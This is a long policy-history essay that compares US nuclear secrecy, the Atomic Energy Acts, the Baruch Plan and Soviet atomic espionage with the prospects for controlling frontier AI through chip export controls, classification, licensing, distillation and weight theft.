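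Chip-making depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which helps explain why China has found it so hard to catch up. Much of the science is public, but engineers learn to run a chip factory well by running one, and the equipment is even harder to copy. In this respect, comparing chip factories to the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge is more apt than comparing chips to uranium. Export controls give China a strong reason to develop its own chip-making skills, and by 2025 its government was discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's products. Groves noticed a similar reaction when other governments began to nationalize their uranium.

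### How chips differ from fissile material

AI chips have a huge civilian market. Uranium had little commercial value before the war except as a by-product of radium mining and a colouring for glass and ceramics, so two governments could try to buy all of it. No government could buy up the supply of AI chips. Epoch AI expects global spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, about eight times what it would cost to match the Manhattan Project's peak share of the US economy. Among leading AI developers, the five with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest goes to uses such as social media recommendations and less advanced models. Strict controls on every chip would therefore affect many users who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

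A government could instead concentrate on the largest data centres, which are much easier to find than individual chips. Colossus used about as much power as 250,000 households in early 2025. But Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to push companies to spread training across several sites, and this would make it harder to tell which data centres to watch.

Chips also become obsolete quickly, while enough uranium-235 or plutonium for a bomb keeps for thousands of years. This helps whoever controls the supply of chips, because a country needs new ones to keep up. The V100 provided more than 90% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset between 2019 and 2021. By 2023 a newer chip had overtaken it, and by mid-2024 the H100 accounted for over half. The leading supercomputers became about 2.5 times more powerful each year. At that rate, a country that matched the leader in 2025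 and then got no new chips would have about a fortieth of the leader's computing power by 2029.

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 64 in four years. A country with only its 2025 chips would be far behind the leader in 2029, but it could train a model that would have needed 64 times its computing power in 2025. Export controls can therefore help one country stay ahead of another for as long as chips remain hard to get, but they are much less suited to permanently keeping a rival from gaining a particular dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking.

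Producing fissile material got easier too. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States succeeded in separating uranium isotopes with centrifuges, which Ord says were about 50 times more efficient than other methods. Centrifuges made the plants cheaper but did not remove the need for them.

The largest difference is that people can copy a finished model. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), Wellerstein said that written information is rarely enough to reproduce a technology like the bomb, because that also takes skills and a vast industry. He named computer virus code as an exception, since the code is itself the finished technology. Model weights are similar to virus code in this way, so a thief who copied them would get far more than the Soviet Union got from Fuchs's description of the bomb.

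The thief would still need chips to run the model, though far fewer than the developer needed to train it. A country with a small supply could probably run a stolen frontier model for its intelligence agencies, but not for a hundred million customers.

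## The Atomic Energy Act and the legal limits on classifying AI research

When Japan surrendered, the US Army was running a secret industry with no permanent legal basis. Its control rested on contracts, wartime patent orders and scientists' and editors' willingness to keep quiet, much of which would lapse when the war ended. The historian Michael Falcone points out in the roundtable by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues that the American state had almost no system of secrecy until the 1940s, when it improvised one. After the war, Congress had to choose between military and civilian control at home, while diplomats tried to place the most dangerous activities under an international body.

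### Military or civilian control

The wartime leadership made the first proposal, the May-Johnson bill, which would have given sweeping powers to a new atomic commission. President Truman urged Congress to pass it on 3 October 1945, and Groves, Bush and Conant testified in favour of it. According to Gosling, Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, with some misgivings, but many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge did not. They thought it would keep nuclear research under military control, which they had tolerated only because of the war. They particularly disliked its penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security breaches.

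The scientists organized and lobbied in Washington, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November, according to the American Physical Society. On 20 December, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge.

Groves objected that McMahon's bill had weak security provisions and gave the military too small a role. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History credits him with persuading Vandenberg to add a military liaison board. The House voted to put a military representative on the commission itself, but TIME reported that the House backed down in negotiations with the Senate.

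The scientists won on civilian control but lost on secrecy. McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that the drafters found it hard to separate the two. Then, in early 1946, news broke of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada, and Congress worried that the Espionage Act was too weak. The final law covered nearly all information about atomic energy. It allowed the death penalty for the worst offences, though the scientists had complained about penalties of ten years in prison.

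### The Baruch Plan

The United States, Britain and Canada agreed in November 1945 to seek international control through the United Nations. In December the Soviet government accepted a UN atomic commission, on condition that it answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, led the committee that worked out an American position. Its main advisers were a board under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, with Oppenheimer as the resident physicist. Their Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the materials and plants needed for atomic weapons anywhere in the world. The authority would run the dangerous activities itself, so it would depend less on inspecting governments. According to Alex Wellerstein,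 quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan concentrated on uranium because Oppenheimer wanted control to rest on something other than secrecy.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to several presidents, to present the plan. Baruch kept most of it but insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no country could veto. He announced it at the UN on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with countries banning atomic weapons first and discussing enforcement only afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the next six months as a debate in name only, since neither side showed any sign of changing its position. On 31 December the UN commission voted ten to none for the American proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland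 abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from going further.

Hatz reviews several explanations offered by researchers who look to this episode for lessons about AI. One group argues that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals would see a similar AI proposal the same way. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame rising Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics. They still think the episode shows that a new technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible.

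Fairer terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's files, reports that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. But a Soviet scientific adviser had warned a month earlier that the country's position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification, so the proposal may have been partly for show. In August 1945 Stalin had also launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The United States would not surrender its bombs until controls were in place, because it was demobilizing its army while Soviet troops remained in Europe.

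The Atomic Energy Act became law on 1 August 1946, six weeks after Gromyko's reply, while the talks were still under way. It barred sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country, even Britain, until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked.

### State ownership under the Act of 1946

The U.S. Congress opened the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* by admitting that nobody could yet tell how civilian atomic energy would change society, so the law would need revising. The act created an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time members, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent. The commission took over the Manhattan Project's plants, bombs, contracts and patents.

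The Army and Navy had a liaison committee that could take its objections to their civilian secretaries and, through them, to the President. The President had to approve bomb production at least once a year and could order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. From the Eisenhower administration onward, the military held nearly all the weapons but still needed presidential authority to use them, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

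Congress also made sure it would know more than it had during the war. It set up a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives and required the commission to keep them "fully and currently informed".

The Act gave the commission ownership of all fissile material in the country, including any produced later. Private laboratories could hold some with permission. The commission also owned every plant for producing fissile material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Contractors could still operate the commission's plants, so the wartime arrangement at Hanford and Oak Ridge could continue.

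Congress gave the state outright ownership of fissile material but was less strict about natural uranium. People could own uranium privately, though they needed a licence to sell or export it once it was out of the ground. The commission could buy or take it, and the government reserved the uranium on public land for itself.

Anyone who lost property under these rules had a right to fair compensation. An owner who thought the commission's offer too low could collect half of it and sue for the rest. Compensation cost the government little in 1946, because it had already paid for almost everything it was claiming. If Congress took ownership of frontier models on the same terms, the government would owe compensation to the companies that built them.

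The patent rules went beyond the wartime policy of having the government patent everything first. Congress banned new patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation. Inventors of anything useful for these purposes had to report it to the commission, normally within 60 days, unless they had described it in a patent application. Patents on civilian uses survived, but the commission could require the owner to license them for a royalty.

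### Restricted Data

Congress also created a new category of secret, Restricted Data. It covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was information the commission decided it could safely release.

Anything that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, which is why people call it "born secret" or "born classified". Officials can only decide to release it. For most other government secrets, an official first has to decide that the information should be secret. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that probably about three people wrote and checked this part of the law.

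The penalties depended on what the person intended:

- Someone who disclosed Restricted Data in order to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment, if the jury recommended it.
- Someone who did so to give a foreign country an advantage could get up to twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine.
- Someone who merely had reason to believe that the information would be used in either way could get up to ten years and a $10,000 fine.

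Only the Attorney General could authorize a prosecution. The commission could also ask a court to stop a violation before it happened.

These restrictions applied regardless of who had produced the information. Quist notes that a private person could legally discover Restricted Data but could not pass it on to anyone without authorization. In principle, inventors could lose the right to keep their own work because they lacked a security clearance.

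The government used this power sparingly. In March 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on uranium centrifuges, and they did. In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy ruled that some privately produced information on separating isotopes with lasers was Restricted Data. By then, the department's regulations required the Secretary or the deputy to make any such decision personally and in writing. The Federation of American Scientists, a group that monitors government secrecy, calls the policy of classifying private work "constitutionally questionable". Because the magazine and the centrifuge companies complied, no court had to decide whether the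 policy was constitutional.

### The changes of 1954

The 1946 rules left little room for a nuclear power industry. A company could not own reactor fuel, and Restricted Data covered most of the information needed to build a reactor. From 1951 the commission let some firms study its reactor work, and by the end of 1954 eighteen groups were taking part. Meanwhile, President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries.

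On 30 August 1954 Congress replaced the law with a new Act that moved the state from owning reactors to licensing them (U.S. Congress, 1954). Private companies could now build and run power reactors if the commission approved. The Act set up a system of construction permits and operating licences, with hearings and court review.

The definition of Restricted Data hardly changed, except that it now expressly included the design of weapons, but Congress made it easier to release information. The commission had previously been allowed to publish only what would not harm national defence. It could now publish anything that posed no "undue risk", and it had to keep reviewing the information it held. In April 1955 the commission also began giving permits to companies that needed secret data for civilian business.

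Congress relaxed full state control of nuclear power after eight years, before the country had a commercial nuclear industry, whereas frontier AI is already a commercial industry.

### The Progressive case

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for the Wisconsin magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that the information was already public and that government secrecy gave people a false sense of security. One of its editors asked the Department of Energy, which had taken over the commission's classified information, to check the article's technical details. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued.

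A prior restraint is a government order that stops publication in advance. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country.

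In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the federal judge, Warren (1979), thought the government had made its case against publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He did not believe the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb also takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he found concepts in it that were vital to the bomb and that he could not find in the public literature, and he thought these could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. One of the government's experts was Bethe, whose own article the Atomic Energy Commission had cut in 1950.

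Warren gave three reasons for treating the case differently from the Pentagon Papers. Those papers were about past events, the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment, and no specific law had banned their publication. He also relied on a "disparity of risk": wrongly stopping the magazine would violate its rights but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war. In late March he issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against publishing the technical sections. As far as he knew, it was the first order of its kind in American history.

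The disparity-of-risk argument is powerful, but on its own it could justify stopping almost any publication if the feared disaster were large enough, however small the chance that the publication would cause it. Warren's ruling is more convincing where he looked at what the article contained and who could use it.

The order did not keep the information secret for long. While the case was on appeal, a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter with essentially the same information, and the government dropped its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records that the appeal was dismissed on 1 October. The magazine ran the article in November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

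No higher court ruled on whether private speech can be born secret, and Warren's decision does not bind other judges. He said he would have granted the injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act, because the government had proved such serious harm. His ruling therefore leaves open whether the government could stop someone from publishing Restricted Data that was secret by law but not especially dangerous.

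### Could Congress make AI research secret?

Mark and Scher examine two ways the US government could control dangerous AI. It could classify research, as it does nuclear data, or require developers to get approval before training or releasing certain models. They consider both policies sound but expect classification to face the harder constitutional test.

Academic papers on AI are speech, and the First Amendment probably protects commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. Classifying a paper would not in itself stop anyone from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were classified, and the government still had to ask a court to stop newspapers from publishing them. To block an AI paper the same way, the government would have to seek a prior restraint and prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

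In 1979 the government could point to Hiroshima and decades of bomb tests. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated comparable destruction. The hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview somewhat strengthens the case for secrecy, but it is evidence about one finished model. To block a paper, the government would have to show that publishing a particular training method would cause such damage, even though developers could use the same method to build harmless models.

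Mark and Scher expect the courts to treat model weights differently from the algorithms used in training. Engineers write training algorithms in ordinary programming languages, discuss them with colleagues and teach them to students. In the 1990s, judges in the Bernstein case over encryption software treated code that people use in this way as speech. Weights instruct a machine, and people don't communicate ideas by discussing individual weights. A ban on publishing weights might therefore not restrict speech.

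A company could reply that a language model exists to produce text. Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect this text as the user's speech, though not as the model's own. On that view, a ban on releasing a model would take away a tool for speaking, and the company would have at least an arguable case. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or the output of language models counts as speech.

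Even if the First Amendment applies, a licensing system would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban on research. Courts accept licences that affect speech if the rules are clear, decisions come quickly, applicants can appeal to a judge, and the government has to justify each refusal. They are also more lenient towards rules about what software does than towards rules about what it communicates. A test of whether a model gives instructions for biological weapons would be hard to defend as a rule about what software does, because it depends on the content of the text. If courts treated it as a rule about communication, the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly written rule.

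Mark and Scher think it could meet that standard. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in skills such as conflict resolution, without requiring proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. A court might similarly accept a future danger as a reason to keep a model from the public. The analogy works best for biological weapons. Mark and Scher concede that some judges may find the idea of humans losing control of AI too abstract.

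### Why existing laws are a weak basis

Mark and Scher find that no existing agency has clear authority to do either. Presidents are most likely to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden used as authority for his now-revoked executive order on AI. It lets the President put defence orders ahead of private contracts, punish the hoarding of scarce materials and require companies to provide information.

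These powers are meant to increase supplies for national defence, whereas controlling AI would mean restricting it. Read broadly, they could let the President order cloud companies to serve government-approved customers first, or require reports on large training runs. Advanced chips might count as a scarce material, but model weights would not, since anyone who has them can copy them. Nobody challenged Biden's order in court before his successor revoked it, so this broad reading remains untested.

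Recent Supreme Court decisions have made it riskier to stretch an old law in this way. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court struck down a climate regulation because Congress had not clearly authorized an agency to decide a question of such economic and political importance. A rule limiting which AI models companies could release would almost certainly raise a question of that kind. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher therefore conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, though they allow that emergency powers might be enough in a true emergency.

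Export controls, another existing power, already restrict some AI technology. But they regulate what passes to foreigners, whereas the Atomic Energy Act also restricts what one American researcher may tell another.

A new agency would also be slow. Before a major regulation takes effect, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review the draft, the public gets a month or two to comment, and the budget office can then take another 90 days to review the final version. A separate law on government paperwork can add more than half a year if the agency wants to send companies a standard set of questions. By the time a rule takes effect, developers may have replaced the models it covers. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from these steps. That would make it faster, but companies and the public would lose their main chances to object before a rule took effect.

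### Objections to an Atomic Energy Act for AI

Classification would also be very hard to enforce. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, leaked top-secret documents in online chat rooms, even though he had a security clearance and knew the penalties. Many AI researchers work outside government and have never had a clearance. Prosecution also risks revealing more of the secret at a public trial. And information is easier to spread now than it was when publication in a single newspaper defeated the injunction against *The Progressive*, because researchers can post papers online.

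Deciding what to classify would also be difficult. McMahon's drafters could not separate basic nuclear science from weapons technology, so they restricted nearly all of both. They could do this because most of the leading researchers already worked for the government under secrecy rules, and few businesses depended on the field. A similarly broad definition for AI would cover the daily work of university departments and companies, including work on medical software and translation tools. A narrow definition would need constant revision as methods changed.

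Wellerstein doubts that secrecy did much to limit the spread even of nuclear weapons. In his view, money, politics, allies and sabotage usually mattered more to whether a country got the bomb. He told D'Agostino that the best case for secrecy is that it may add some delay and expense, which gives diplomats more time. He does not think this argument is foolish, but says evidence for it is hard to find.

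Classifying AI research might also delay its spread, but probably for less time, because researchers abroad could keep working on the same problems and publishing their results. Licensing the release of model weights looks more practical, because only a few companies train frontier models and an agency can review each release beforehand. The agency would have to make the right decision the first time, because no court order could recall copies that people had already downloaded.

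## How the nuclear monopoly ended, and how AI capability spreads

The United States was the only country with a working atomic bomb for four years and six weeks. During that time its government owned the country's nuclear plants, controlled most of the world's high-grade uranium ore with Britain, and from 1946 could seek the death penalty for the worst leaks. The Soviet Union and other countries built the bomb anyway, though most of the others took much longer. The dates below come from Ord.

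| Country | First atomic bomb | Years after the US | First hydrogen bomb | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 1 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

The Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviets' first true one came in 1955. Even using the 1955 date, the American lead was a year shorter for the hydrogen bomb than for the atomic bomb.

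### What Soviet spies passed on

In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. Lyman Briggs had kept the British papers in his safe, so American scientists learned of the British findings at about the same time as Soviet intelligence, and perhaps slightly later. By one Soviet estimate, spies eventually supplied about 10,000 typewritten pages.

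Some of the most useful information was that an approach worked. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium and moderator were evenly mixed, and had correctly calculated that these would need enriched uranium. In 1943 spies reported that the British and Americans were planning reactors that used natural uranium. According to Ord, the Soviet physicists then looked at other arrangements and found the efficient lattice almost immediately.

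Other spies supplied designs. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, came to Los Alamos with the British mission in 1944. He gave Soviet intelligence a detailed account of the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction can spread through it. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist at Los Alamos, separately offered his help that year and described the same design. David Greenglass, a machinist there, added details of the explosive charges. Having several sources mattered because Soviet scientists worried that the Americans might be feeding them false information, and they had reason to think Stalin would have them shot if the first test failed.

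The implosion design also made Western control of uranium less effective. The historian Michael Gordin points out that Soviet ore was good enough for making plutonium, while separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb would have been slower and more expensive. But plutonium does not work in the simpler type of bomb, which fires one piece of fissile material into another, so the Soviet Union could make full use of its poor ore only if its scientists knew or could work out how to build an implosion bomb.

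### Why the Army did not catch them

Groves's security officers mainly tried to stop German spies and careless talk and to hide the project from Congress and the public, and they largely succeeded. After the war, Groves told Congress that his security force had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions rather than on finding disloyal people. The Army shared the job of catching spies with the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and the two distrusted each other. Groves relied on British vetting for Fuchs and the other members of the British mission.

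The spies were also unusually hard to spot. Few of them spied for money, and Ord writes that some reacted with disgust when Soviet officers offered to pay for their time. Many were communists, as were many of the physicists the project needed. The Soviet Union was an ally, and the United States was openly sending it weapons and industrial information. Hall told his contact that the Soviet Union should not have to face blackmail at a peace conference.

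American and British codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949 from Soviet telegrams sent during the war. He confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test. Hall did not confess under questioning, and the US government did not prosecute him because doing so would have revealed that it could read Soviet messages. He admitted to spying only after the government released those messages in 1995.

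### How much time espionage saved

Ord gives one to two years as the usual estimate of the time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the programme, puts the saving at two to three years, because he thinks Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. Gordin doubts that the scientists saved any time, because they checked and adapted so much of what the spies sent, though he accepts that the reports spared them a lot of uncertainty. Alex Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the scientists used Fuchs's data to coordinate their research, to check results and as a goal to reach, rather than as a blueprint.

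Gordin is probably too sceptical about how much time espionage saved. The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American one, and it is usually easier to check a design than to invent it. A saving of one to three years seems plausible, though this is an informed judgment and nobody can calculate the figure. Holloway and Gordin agree that the Soviet Union would have got the bomb within a few years anyway. It had strong physicists and chemists, who had done much of the basic work on chain reactions before the German invasion.

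### American forecasts and the test of August 1949

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the official American forecasts. In October 1946, intelligence analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Their forecasts became more precise but less accurate as they studied the question further. By July 1948, they thought the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the most likely was mid-1953. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. British intelligence came somewhat closer, with a forecast of January 1951.

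Both governments erred mainly by underestimating the Soviet Union's uranium supply. Analysts estimated Soviet ore reserves from prewar geological surveys and assumed that a shortage would offset whatever the Soviet Union gained from spying or captured German scientists. They did not know about deposits in the Urals that Soviet miners were already working.

The analysts had evidence that should have changed their minds. In January 1947 a source inside a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was making uranium metal, and the analysts calculated that it was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. In June they acknowledged that the shipments pointed to two large plutonium reactors,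 but they dismissed the idea because, by their own estimate, the Soviet Union did not have enough ore to run them.

Steury also blames the analysts' method. They based their timetable for the Soviet programme on the American one, although the Soviet Union could draw on published and stolen American information and already knew that a bomb could work. The analysts gave the subject little attention, too. None of the roughly 80 estimates their office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

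The US government nearly lacked the means to detect the Soviet test. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had pushed for a way to detect foreign explosions because he feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor". But according to the National Security Archive, a full monitoring system was not yet in place. An Air Force plane collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific on 3 September, and President Truman announced the test twenty days later.

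### The Smyth Report and what Hiroshima gave away

The US government itself published a great deal about the project. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official account by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report covered separating uranium isotopes, building reactors and producing plutonium. It left out implosion and some technical details.

Groves had commissioned the Smyth Report as a security measure. Thousands of scientists were about to go home, reporters were asking questions, and he expected much of the story to come out. By publishing some of it, he could tell everyone exactly what they were allowed to discuss and threaten to prosecute anyone who went further. Officials also thought that voters should know about something so important, and that the Soviet Union would soon find out most of what the report revealed anyway.

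Ord and Gordin disagree about how much the Smyth Report helped Soviet scientists. Ord thinks it helped relatively little, mainly by confirming what spies had already told them. Gordin considers it a general guide to the American methods, a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for the thousands of engineers who joined the Soviet programme. They may both be right, because the report would have added little for the few senior people who could see the stolen documents, while engineers without that access could learn much more from it.

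One omission backfired. The first printing included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which some fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the second printing, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the change and realized that the problem was important.

Once the Army had used the bomb, Groves could no longer keep its most valuable secret, which was that it could be built. Before August 1945, no government knew whether an atomic bomb would take a few years or several decades. Ord compares starting a programme to bidding in an auction where even the losers pay. Hiroshima removed most of the risk that the money would be wasted. Stalin had known about the American project for years and had approved a Soviet one in 1942, but Barak notes that he massively increased its resources only after Hiroshima.

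### Britain's exclusion

Britain had helped start the American programme, but by early 1943 the Americans were telling it very little. On 19 August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement to repair the partnership. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information about it to other countries unless both agreed. They set up the Combined Policy Committee to oversee the work. Churchill left it to the President to decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. British scientists then moved to the United States, and about two dozen of them, including Fuchs, worked at Los Alamos.

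In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the United States and Britain should continue full atomic cooperation after Japan's defeat. They made this agreement and an earlier one in secret, and most members of Congress had never heard of either when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended Britain's privileged access to the American programme. Senator McMahon later told the British that he would have written the law differently if he had known about the agreements.

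The British government secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and other members of Britain's wartime mission brought back what they had learned. Britain tested the bomb on 3 October 1952 off the coast of Western Australia. Congress allowed close cooperation with Britain on nuclear weapons again in 1958, after the British had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

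The exclusion delayed Britain's bomb and made it more expensive, but did not prevent it. Britain finished three years after the Soviet Union, even though British scientists had worked inside the American laboratory. The Soviet Union had begun its crash programme 17 months before Britain and spent far more on it. By then, a government's willingness to spend mattered more than how much of the secret it had.

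### How far behind the followers are in AI

Several organizations estimate how many months pass before other developers match the best AI models. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its estimates for models that anyone can download. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates Chinese models on its own set of tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability, and published its first public comparison in July 2026 as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

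| Source | Published | Models compared with the frontier | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | covers 2023 onwards | Chinese models | General | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models | General | 4 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
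| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight models | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The two groups of followers overlap heavily, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the tests that DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which included tests that are not public, found it comparable to a model released eight months earlier. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, close to the best American model. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are better evidence. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the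 chip export controls and would like them to work, but CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. Scores bunch together when most leading models can pass a test, so a difference of a few percent can represent many months of progress.

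The trend is unclear. AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was between six and ten months for most of 2025, had narrowed. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the general gap for open-weight models widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Ahmed warned in November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese developers as much as nine months behind. A lag of four to eight months fits most of the measurements. All of them depend on models that outsiders can test, so they miss any lead that companies have in models they keep private.

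A lead of four to eight months is between a twelfth and a sixth of the time the United States had the bomb to itself. But the two periods aren't directly comparable, because the Soviet test ended the American monopoly for good, while an AI developer can stay six months ahead for years if it keeps improving its models. Any particular ability, such as finding flaws in a given kind of software, still stays exclusive for only about six months.

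### Distillation and theft

A developer can distill another company's model by sending it many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. The developer's model gains some of the other model's ability, even though the developer never has the other model's weights.

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how well this can work, using its own models. It trained a smaller model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large R1 model, and the smaller model then solved 73% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by trial and error, without R1's examples, that version solved only 47%.

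American companies accuse Chinese developers of training on their models' outputs without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence against DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These are accusations by competitors, and even if they are accurate, the number of exchanges does not measure how much of a Chinese model's ability came from them.

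Distillation may not copy all of a model's abilities. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American and British government testers found that it did well on standard tests but was well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder suggests that this is because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a developer who collects Claude's answers will get few examples of that skill. The testers had switched the filters off, so they saw abilities that ordinary customers could not use.

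If that is right, a company can slow the spread of a dangerous skill by withholding it from the public. But the evidence is thin, because CAISI based its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on a single test with 41 tasks, and GLM-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's general ability matched that of an American model released about six months earlier, while its hacking ability matched that of one released only four months earlier. Either Z.ai relied less on distillation than Moonshot is supposed to have, or developers have other ways to teach a model to hack.

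There is less public evidence about stolen weights. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Ding took engineering information, much like the spies who copied plans of the Oak Ridge plants. His buyers would still have had to build something with it, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the trained model itself.

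### Independent discovery

Developers can also work out the same ideas for themselves. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to keep competitors from copying it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many of the same tasks, and published its method. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

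Just by announcing o1, OpenAI showed its competitors that this kind of training worked and was worth paying for, as the US government had shown at Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could be built. An AI company can hardly avoid revealing this if it wants customers, whereas the Manhattan Project could keep its result secret until the first bomb was ready.

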